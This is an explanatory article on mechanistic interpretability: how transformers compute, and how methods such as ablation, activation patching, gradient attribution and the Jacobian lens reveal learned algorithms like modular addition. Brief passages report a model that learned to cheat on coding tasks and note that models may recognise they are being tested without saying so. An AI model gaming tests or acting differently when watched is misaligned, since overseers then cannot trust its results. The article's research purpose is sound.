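# What Mechanistic Analysis of Artificial Neural Networks Reveals About Learned Computation

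## What is there to understand inside a trained network?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It might turn the pixels of a photograph into scores for "cat" and "dog", or a stretch of text into scores for the word that might follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a particular trained network computes the second list from the first. The field exists because of how people make these networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Chris Olah, who did much to start the field, said in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that nobody knows how to directly write a program that classifies images or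 translates text really well, yet people can train networks that do both.

### Weights, activations and training

A network works in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple bend, often a rule that replaces any negative total with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

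The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$, together called the network's parameters, are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would reduce to one multiplication and could compute only what a single layer can.

Training chooses the weights, and it takes surprisingly little code. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of plain Python, and remarks that "everything else is just efficiency". According to a digest of the post, The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), the model has 4,192 parameters and trains on 32,000 first names, one character at a time, with 27 possible symbols (the letters and a boundary marker). The weights start out random, so the model at first gives each symbol about the same probability. The loss,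 which measures how badly the model predicts, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. An even guess among 27 symbols has a loss of $\ln 27$, or about 3.3.

Gradient descent then lowers that number. For every weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly, and the program moves the weight a small step the other way:

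$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size (Karpathy uses a refinement of this rule called Adam). After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, so the model typically gives the right character a probability of around 9%, up from about 4%. None of the 200 lines contains a rule about names, such as which letters tend to follow a "q". Training stored whatever the model has learned about such patterns in the 4,192 numbers, without anyone entering it by hand.

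### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which repeat two kinds of layer many times. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a web page that runs one of them, OpenAI's GPT-2, in the reader's browser. Given one of the page's prompts, "Data visualization empowers users to", the model scores every possible next word.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Empowers" becomes "em" and "powers", so the prompt has six tokens. Each token corresponds to a row in a table called the embedding. For a model of this type, Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows a table of 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, with 768 numbers in each. GPT-2 adds a second vector to this row to encode the token's place in the sequence. The result is six vectors,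 one per position, and each starts what researchers call a residual stream.

The name comes from a description of the transformer that suits people who want to take it apart. In Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Nothing gets overwritten unless some layer happens to add the negative of what was there. At any depth, then, the stream at a position is a plain sum:

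$$x = x_{\text{embedding}} + \text{(everything the earlier layers have added)}$$

(This leaves aside a rescaling step at the entrance to each layer.)

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from that position and each earlier one, and turns the matches into percentages $A_{ij}$. It then adds to position $i$ a mixture of material from the positions $j$:

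$$\text{output}_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,x_j$$

The percentages determine where the head takes information from, while the two weight matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes and in what form it delivers it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, which makes it easier to work out what a head does. In the example, the model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, "to", which initially contains nothing about data or visualization. Attention heads have to bring that information in. A transformer with no layers could only predict from the current token, so at best it would learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

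An MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which is a layer of neurons of the kind described above, follows each attention layer. It works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron's weights determine which pattern in the stream activates it and what it adds to the stream when active.

At the end, one last multiplication turns the vector at "to" into 50,257 scores called logits. To get probabilities, the program exponentiates the logits and divides by the total:

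$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user sets the temperature, $T$. In the demonstration by Cho and colleagues, which considers only five leading candidates, a low temperature gives "visualize" about 73%, "create" 16% and "see" 7%, with "make" and "easily" sharing the rest. A high temperature gives each of the five between 19% and 22%, though the logits have not changed. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

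Some of the newest models use several streams instead of one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, carries four parallel streams of 4,096 numbers at each position and mixes them with small learned matrices. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off the mixing in layers 22 to 42, and the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 1.9%. Doing the same in the earlier layers raised it by 41%. So the additive picture holds almost intact for each stream in the second half of that model, but needs amending in the first half. According to *GHC* (2026), several other recent models use a variant without mixing.

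### Why the arithmetic is not an explanation

Given enough time, a person could do every step above by hand and arrive at "visualize" without knowing why it ranked above "create". In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) used artificial networks to ask what it would take to say we understood a network if we already knew every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) reported that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they had reached that understanding. They could point to the weights and the elementary operations, but could not otherwise explain how a network tells a cat from a dog.

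Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. A programmer writes source code with named variables and recognisable steps, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of instructions that a machine can run but a human can hardly read. The network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the machine that runs it, and its activations to the machine's memory. Someone who has only the binary can copy it, run it and log every byte, but will not understand it until they work out which parts of memory stand for which quantities. For example, they cannot interpret an instruction to add 5 to a memory location without knowing what that location holds.

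A trained network may contain no tidy program to recover. A reverse engineer of a commercial program knows that a readable version once existed. But training, as Olah pointed out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, goes straight from an objective to parameters, with no source code in between.

Lillicrap and Kording suspected that the interesting trained networks have no short, understandable description, because what they compute can't be compressed enough. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. No one has found a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well, despite long effort. Attempts to compress networks that classify photographs stalled at roughly 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were not readable. Much of the information such a network needs consists of separate facts that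 can't be summarized, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. On this view, the things worth understanding are the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which all fit on a page.

Olah's comparison suggests a reply. A compiled operating system is also enormous, but people can eventually understand it because they can study it one piece at a time. The disagreement is partly about what kind of explanation to seek. Lillicrap and Kording wanted a compact account of the whole, whereas Olah promises a very long account with legible parts. A network could easily contain both some readable procedures and a great many facts that can only be listed. Finding out how much of each it contains requires examining it.

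### Three kinds of finding

Research on the inside of networks produces claims of quite different strength, which the example prompt can illustrate. Four of the five leading candidates after "users to" were verbs. If an investigator checked thousands of similar prompts and found that GPT-2 reliably favours a verb there, that finding would describe the model's behaviour and would require no access to its inside.

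Suppose next that the investigator trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to tell from the residual stream whether a verb is due. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not need, and other work in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered to the model's output.

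Describing a mechanism makes a stronger claim still, because it means explaining which parts do what and how they interact to produce the behaviour. For the verb, the explanation would have to name the heads and neurons that put the information into the stream, identify the later parts that respond to it, and show how their output raises the logits of verbs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes a similar definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of parts, their operations and their organisation. All three need evidence. Hu and colleagues point out that if deleting a component changes the output, this shows that the component matters but not what it does. A list of what each component does would still not show how the components depend on one another.

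Researchers agree less on how complete an account has to be. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as a full specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues use a standard that critics can check, which is whether knowledge of the mechanisms lets someone predict what the network will do or achieve some practical goal with it.

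Such accounts use two more terms. The first, feature, means a property of the input or task that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons (sometimes just one). For example, many image classifiers have a feature for the presence of a curve at a certain angle. Olah concedes that the word is hard to define. A definition limited to properties people can put into words would exclude anything a network has found for which people have no concept. But if any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed, and admits that this is fuzzy.

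A circuit is a set of connected parts, usually features and the weights between them, that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation.

### The Circuits programme

Interpretability research is older than this vocabulary, and much of it addressed other questions. Sharkey and colleagues trace one line of work that builds models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. As networks grew, many researchers turned to explaining single decisions, like why a model classified a picture as a wolf. Methods such as LIME and SHAP score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. These scores can help someone challenge a particular decision, but they don't show what the network did with the input.

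In March 2020, a group at OpenAI proposed a more laborious approach in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). They asked what would happen if researchers took individual neurons, and even individual weights, as seriously as biologists take cells, and spent thousands of hours tracing their connections. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights link features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, an image classifier.

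The network's curve detectors respond to curved edges, each at its own angle, and get much of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between a crude detector and a full one at the same angle form a five-by-five grid, because the later neuron takes input from a small patch of the image. When the grid is displayed as a picture, the strong positive weights trace a curve. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along the right arc. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. In later layers, the group found a circuit for dog heads with separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Nobody designed this circuit, and the group was somewhat surprised that gradient descent could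 find it.

They also found neurons that fit the scheme badly. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The group attributed this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. They acknowledged having only anecdotal evidence for the claim that different networks converge on the same circuits.

Studying single neurons was not new either. Researchers had been visualising what activates them for years, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount that when the programme's methods reached language models, specialists in that area complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their techniques. The 2020 essay added the requirement that researchers making a claim about a neuron specify which weights produce its response and which later neurons use that response, so that someone could edit a weight and see whether the prediction held.

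This approach limited researchers to small circuits and models. In the 2021 interview, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the biggest language models already had hundreds of billions. When Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers that December, they began with models of at most two layers and removed the MLPs, because they had had much less success in understanding those.

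## What does complete access let an investigator do?

The people who traced the curve detectors had access that nobody studying an animal has. Olah thought their job was much easier than a neuroscientist's, and listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Investigators can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like and read the strength of every connection. They can build inputs that excite a chosen neuron, switch off or rewrite parts of the network, and compare findings with others studying the same network. Decades of work by brilliant neuroscientists have only begun to explain the human brain, so Olah concluded that people who study artificial networks should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible".

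A network small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see what each operation contributes. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

The rule that replaces a negative total with zero is usually called ReLU. The network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do that, so the network needs the hidden neurons. Suppose an investigator has this network and doesn't know how it works.

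### Recording activations and reading weights

Recording comes first because it is the easiest. With only four possible inputs, the complete record fits in a table:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron counts the ones, and the second is active only when both inputs are 1. Recordings like these show when a part is active. Real networks have too many possible inputs to run them all, so researchers take a large sample. Olah mentions noise-free recordings of every neuron's response to millions of images. If the first batch misses something, the investigator can go back to exactly the same neurons.

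A sample could still make $h_2$ look dead if it left out the input (1,1). Even the full table doesn't show that the output depends on $h_2$, because the rest of the network might not use it.

The weights show that it isn't. The weight from $h_2$ to the output is −2, so when both inputs are 1, this neuron subtracts 2 from the count that $h_1$ supplies. The network's complete algorithm is to count the ones, then subtract 2 if there are two of them. Olah says that people willing to look can read algorithms directly off the weights, but also calls doing so tricky. Every weight in the toy network connects quantities with obvious meanings, whereas a neuron's weights in GPT-2 mean little until someone has worked out what the directions in the residual stream represent.

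Most artificial networks reuse the same weights in many places, which greatly reduces the work of understanding them. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each neuron has identical copies at many places in the picture, so anyone who understands one copy understands the rest. By Olah's count, early vision in InceptionV1, even defined very broadly, has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million. Transformers similarly use the same heads and neurons at every position in the text.

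### Switching parts off and swapping their values

Ablation removes a part's contribution to test whether the network needs it. If the investigator sets $h_2$ to zero on the input (1,1), the output rises from 0 to 2. The output doesn't change on the other three inputs, because $h_2$ is already zero there. So the network needs $h_2$ only to get (1,1) right.

Zero was a fair replacement here because $h_2$ is often zero. In larger networks a neuron may never be zero, and researchers often substitute its average, but that can also mislead. The average of $h_2$ over the four inputs is ¼, and substituting it changes the output at (1,0) from 1 to ½. An investigator might then conclude that $h_2$ matters on an input where it does nothing. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) point out in *AtP* that zero and average ablation can both use activations that never occur. They instead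 take the replacement from a run on another real input.

If the investigator chooses that other input carefully, the result is activation patching, which tests whether a part carries a particular difference. Kramár and colleagues define the effect in a way that comes to this:

$$I(n)=m\big(M(x_{\text{clean}}\mid n\leftarrow n(x_{\text{noise}}))\big)-m\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model and $n$ is the part under study, such as a neuron or an attention head. The clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$ is one on which the behaviour occurs, and the reference input $x_{\text{noise}}$ differs from it in a controlled way. The arrow means running the model on the clean input while overwriting $n$ with its value on the reference input. The measure $m$ turns the model's output into one number, often the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

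With (1,1) as the clean input, (1,0) as the reference and $y$ as the measure, copying $h_2$ from the reference run gives an output of 2, an effect of +2. Copying $h_1$ gives −1, an effect of −1. Copying both gives 1, the correct output for (1,0). Changing the second input therefore affects the output in opposite directions through $h_1$ and $h_2$, and patching measures each effect separately. Ablation could not isolate the second input's effect through $h_1$, because setting $h_1$ to zero at (1,1) gives an output of −2, which combines the contributions of both inputs.

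For a language model, the investigator might write a second version of the previous section's prompt, "Data visualization empowers users to", replacing "visualization" with another word that has the same number of tokens. Copying the residual stream from one run to the other, one layer and position at a time, would show where the model holds the difference between the two words and at which layers attention heads carry it to the final position.

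Researchers also copy in the opposite direction, from a clean run into a corrupted one, to see whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in either direction can create a combination of values that no real input produces, such as the $h_1=1$ and $h_2=1$ that gave the toy network's output of −1. A network may also contain backup circuits that take over when another circuit fails. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation and with control experiments that patch unrelated states.

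### Estimating the effects with gradients

Each patch requires running the model again, which soon becomes impractical. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (about 2.6 million neurons at each position). Testing each activation separately would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

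Attribution patching replaces nearly all of those runs with one calculation. The procedure that trains a network already computes slopes backwards through it, and it can just as easily find the slope of the measure with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying each slope by the change in that activation gives an estimate of the patching effect:

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x_{\text{noise}})-n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

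The first factor is how far the activation would move. The second is how steeply the measure changes with the activation at the clean input. If $n$ is a list of numbers, the $\top$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Computing all the estimates for a pair of prompts takes two forward runs and one backward run.

But a slope is reliable only near the input where it is computed. At (1,0), the toy network's output is 1. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is 1 through $h_1$. The total entering $h_2$ is exactly zero, at the bend in the ReLU, where software normally takes the slope to be zero. The gradient therefore predicts that raising $x_2$ to 1 will give an output of 2. The true output is 0, because $h_2$ switches on as $x_2$ rises and subtracts 2.

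The estimate is exact in the other direction. At (1,1) both neurons are active and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, so lowering $x_2$ to 0 should raise the output by 1, and it does. The gradient includes active neurons that could turn off, but it misses inactive ones that the change would turn on.

Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its queries and keys make almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a larger change might redirect the head entirely. They therefore recompute the attention percentages exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward runs. They also found cases where a part's direct effect on the output nearly cancelled its indirect effect through later layers, so that a small error in one wiped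 out the estimate. They advise using the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then checking the shortlist with real patches. These checks will expose a part that looks important and isn't, but they won't find an important part that the gradient left off the shortlist, which is the harder problem.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they took the five parts with the largest true effects and compared those effects with the gradient's estimates. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One GPT-2 head, which helps the model notice that a name has already appeared, ranked 7th by patching and 27th by gradient.

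Most of the error, they argue, comes from the way the rest of the network bends in response to the change. It can be approximated by the next term in the expansion:

$$I-\hat I\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the measure, meaning how the slopes themselves change. Adding this term moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th place. It usually helps, but in one case, where the changes were unusually large, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought that down to 18%.

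The correction assumes smooth activation functions, like those in GPT-2 and similar models. It would not help with the toy network, because a ReLU has no curvature except at the bend. Averaging the slope at several points from $x_2=0$ to $x_2=1$ does work for that network. With five evenly spaced points, including the start, the predicted output at (1,1) is 0.4, and with ten it is 0.2. Integrated gradients, an established method, does much the same but is slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task on a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with roughly 2 to 29 hours for their own single-step correction.

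### The Jacobian lens

Gradients can also help someone read an activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, shows which words an activation tends to make a model produce. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each pairing of an input number with an output number. For each layer $\ell$ the method computes

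$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at some position, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the stream at the last layer, at that position or any later one. The fraction says how much each number in the final stream would move if a number in the earlier one moved slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result is one square matrix per layer, which can then be applied to any activation:

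$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the model's own final matrix, which turns the stream into logits. "Norm" rescales the stream before this step, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The output ranks the whole vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats an intermediate activation as though it were already the final one. This works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model represents things in different coordinates.

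Averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to output from its effect on one prompt. But the average can be wrong for every individual input, as the toy network shows. With the software's convention, the slope of $y$ with respect to $x_2$ is 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,0), 1 at (0,1) and −1 at (1,1). The average is ¼, which matches none of the four. A J-lens reading therefore describes a tendency, and finding out whether an activation mattered on a given prompt still requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues intervened by swapping the amounts of two words' directions in an activation while leaving the rest unchanged. They used the lens to find intermediate steps of reasoning that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

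The lens is also limited to listing single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an instruction hidden in text that a model reads) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a human has to put them together. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the models or the lens are the cause.

### Building an input to order

Suppose a neuron responds to pictures of dogs. It might detect the whole head, an ear, a parting in the fur, or something in the background that often accompanies dogs. More recordings may not settle this, because in photographs these things come together. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the neuron's activation:

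$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\;\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation on image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, with a strength of $\lambda$. Olah's argument for the method is causal. Whatever appears in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron more active, so if the picture shows only an eye, the neuron is probably an eye detector. Olah attaches a caveat about the penalty. Without one the result is often unrecognisable, and with a strong one, part of what looks like the neuron's preference may come from the penalty.

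The toy network shows a further weakness. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the searches for the inputs that most excite $h_1$ and $h_2$ both end at (1,1), even though $h_1$ also responds to one input alone. We therefore learn little from a neuron's best input about what else activates it. The search can also fail to start. At (0.2, 0.3), $h_2$ is inactive and its slope is zero, so no small step increases its activation. Searching over text is harder still, because there are no small steps from one token to the next.

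### Editing, rerunning and retraining

An investigator can test a proposed mechanism by editing a weight. In the toy network, changing −2 to −1 turns "exclusive or" into plain "or", as expected, because the second neuron then reduces the count from two to one. Among Olah's examples, Hilton and colleagues (2020) removed features from a game-playing agent, which blinded it to one particular enemy but preserved its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) went further: they wrote a large piece of a vision network from scratch and inserted it into the original.

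These experiments build on one another because everyone can work on the same network. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting cell in someone else's animal cannot study that cell. Interpretability researchers know that unit 447 in layer 4c of the standard copy of InceptionV1 detects cars, and Olah describes thousands of such "footholds" that the community shares. If a result looks doubtful, a second group can rerun the experiment on the same weights and inputs.

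Retraining asks whether a mechanism was an accident of one training run. XOR has another solution with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

This network gives the same four answers without counting anything. Each neuron detects one of the two cases in which the inputs differ, and ablating $h_2$ now makes the answer wrong at (0,1) instead of (1,1). Training from different random starting weights could produce either network. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the parts that carry out the algorithm. The two networks compute the same thing but differ at the other two levels. The paper argues that researchers should state which level a claim is about, and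 that interpretability research has concentrated on the parts.

Researchers can also change the training data and observe the effect, or compare checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during a training run) to find out when something appeared. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in the J-lens after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before any reinforcement learning (training by reward). Studying only the finished model could not have shown at which stage these words became prominent.

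### Who has the access

All of this requires the weights, and the companies with the most capable models keep theirs private. Gurnee and colleagues ran their main experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can send the model prompts and read its replies, but they cannot record or change its activations. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to the internals because a model may recognise that it is being tested with no sign of this in its written reasoning. The essay *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between insiders and outsiders could widen.

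Outsiders therefore work on open-weight models, which anyone may download. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

An investigator may be free to download a model but unable to run it. The newsletter Understanding AI describes Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, as difficult to run locally. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 500 gigabytes. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts large models so that researchers don't have to run them themselves. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, users can read and alter the models'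 internals remotely, and the models include the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Registration is free, and users send their experiments to the hosted model through a Python package called NNsight.

Storage is the other large expense. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that saving activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is slightly more than a terabyte), or close to 14 kilobytes per token. The total for all sites and layers of that model and the 2-billion-parameter version was about 17,000 tebibytes. Storing the activations was still cheaper than running the models again every time someone wanted the data.

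Google DeepMind needed the activations to train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Most university groups could not afford this, so they depend on the finished tools that companies release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and required storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that makes the Qwen models, covers all layers of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope includes only the residual stream, whereas the Gemma tools also cover the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced in March 2025 the release of the code for Neuronpedia,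 a free website for exploring such features, along with 4 terabytes of datasets.

The J-lens takes much less compute, and outsiders adopted it quickly. Neuronpedia lets users try it on a Qwen model, and the collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has versions for larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Retraining a model or studying how it developed requires the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which most open-weight releases leave out. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by one of its makers, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, by an outsider, provides lenses fitted to a series of those checkpoints. The accompanying notes describe an easy mistake, which is to record what enters a layer instead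 of what leaves it. This produces the lens for the neighbouring layer, which has a similarity of 0.96 to the correct one, so the difference could be mistaken for noise.

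## Can a learned algorithm be recovered in full?

A person chose the weights of the XOR network, so it was certain to contain an algorithm. The standard example of an algorithm recovered from a trained network is modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 is 17 rather than 130. Hours on a twelve-hour clock add in the same way, so three hours after 10 is 1.

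The transformer has a 128-dimensional residual stream and one attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. Each prompt has three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), and the answer comes from the residual stream at the equals sign. The model receives the numbers only as labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and used the rest to test whether it could add pairs it had never seen.

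### Addition by rotation

Training arranged the numbers on circles. Each circle has a whole-number frequency $k$, and the number $a$ lies on it at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding contains the coordinates of that point, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.

At frequency 14, each number lies 14/113 of a turn, or about 45°, beyond the one before it. That puts 50 at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is a full turn plus 38.2°, and 38.2° is the angle for 17, the sum of 50 and 80 modulo 113. A full turn leaves an angle's position unchanged, just as adding 113 leaves a number unchanged modulo 113, so adding two numbers' angles gives the angle of their modular sum.

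The model has only the coordinates, though, and adding coordinates does not add angles. It needs two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

The output weights then compare the resulting point, at the angle $\theta=w_k(a+b)$, with the position of every candidate answer $c$. This takes a third identity:

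$$\cos(\theta-w_kc)=\cos\theta\,\cos(w_kc)+\sin\theta\,\sin(w_kc)$$

The result is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. Adding up the frequencies gives the score, leaving aside that the model weights some frequencies more heavily than others:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),\qquad p=113$$

One circle would be enough in principle, but it leaves almost no margin for error. At frequency 1, the correct answer 17 scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores 0.998. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies:

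| Frequency $k$ | $c=17$ | $c=18$ | $c=33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The five waves all peak together only at 17. The wrong answers with the highest scores are 33 and 1, both 16 away from 17. Three of the circles hardly distinguish 33 from 17, but the other two separate them. 17's lead of 2.4 becomes a near-certainty once the model multiplies the scores by a large enough factor and exponentiates them.

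### How good is the evidence?

The first clue came from the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and later parts of the model used five of those. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

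The activations fit the identities closely. For the cosine at frequency 14, the output weights use a combination of neurons that is approximately 44.6 times the product of the two cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines. The identity requires these two coefficients to be equal, and they differ by about 2%. For each of the ten combinations, the single term that the identity predicts accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation. The network produces about 1.4 million logits, one for each pair of inputs and each candidate answer, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of their variance.

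The researchers used ablations to test whether the model depends on these waves. Its original loss was very low, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among 113 answers (about 4.73). A simple formula in one frequency could approximate each of 433 of the 512 neurons, and substituting these formulas for the neurons' real activations raised the loss by only 3%.

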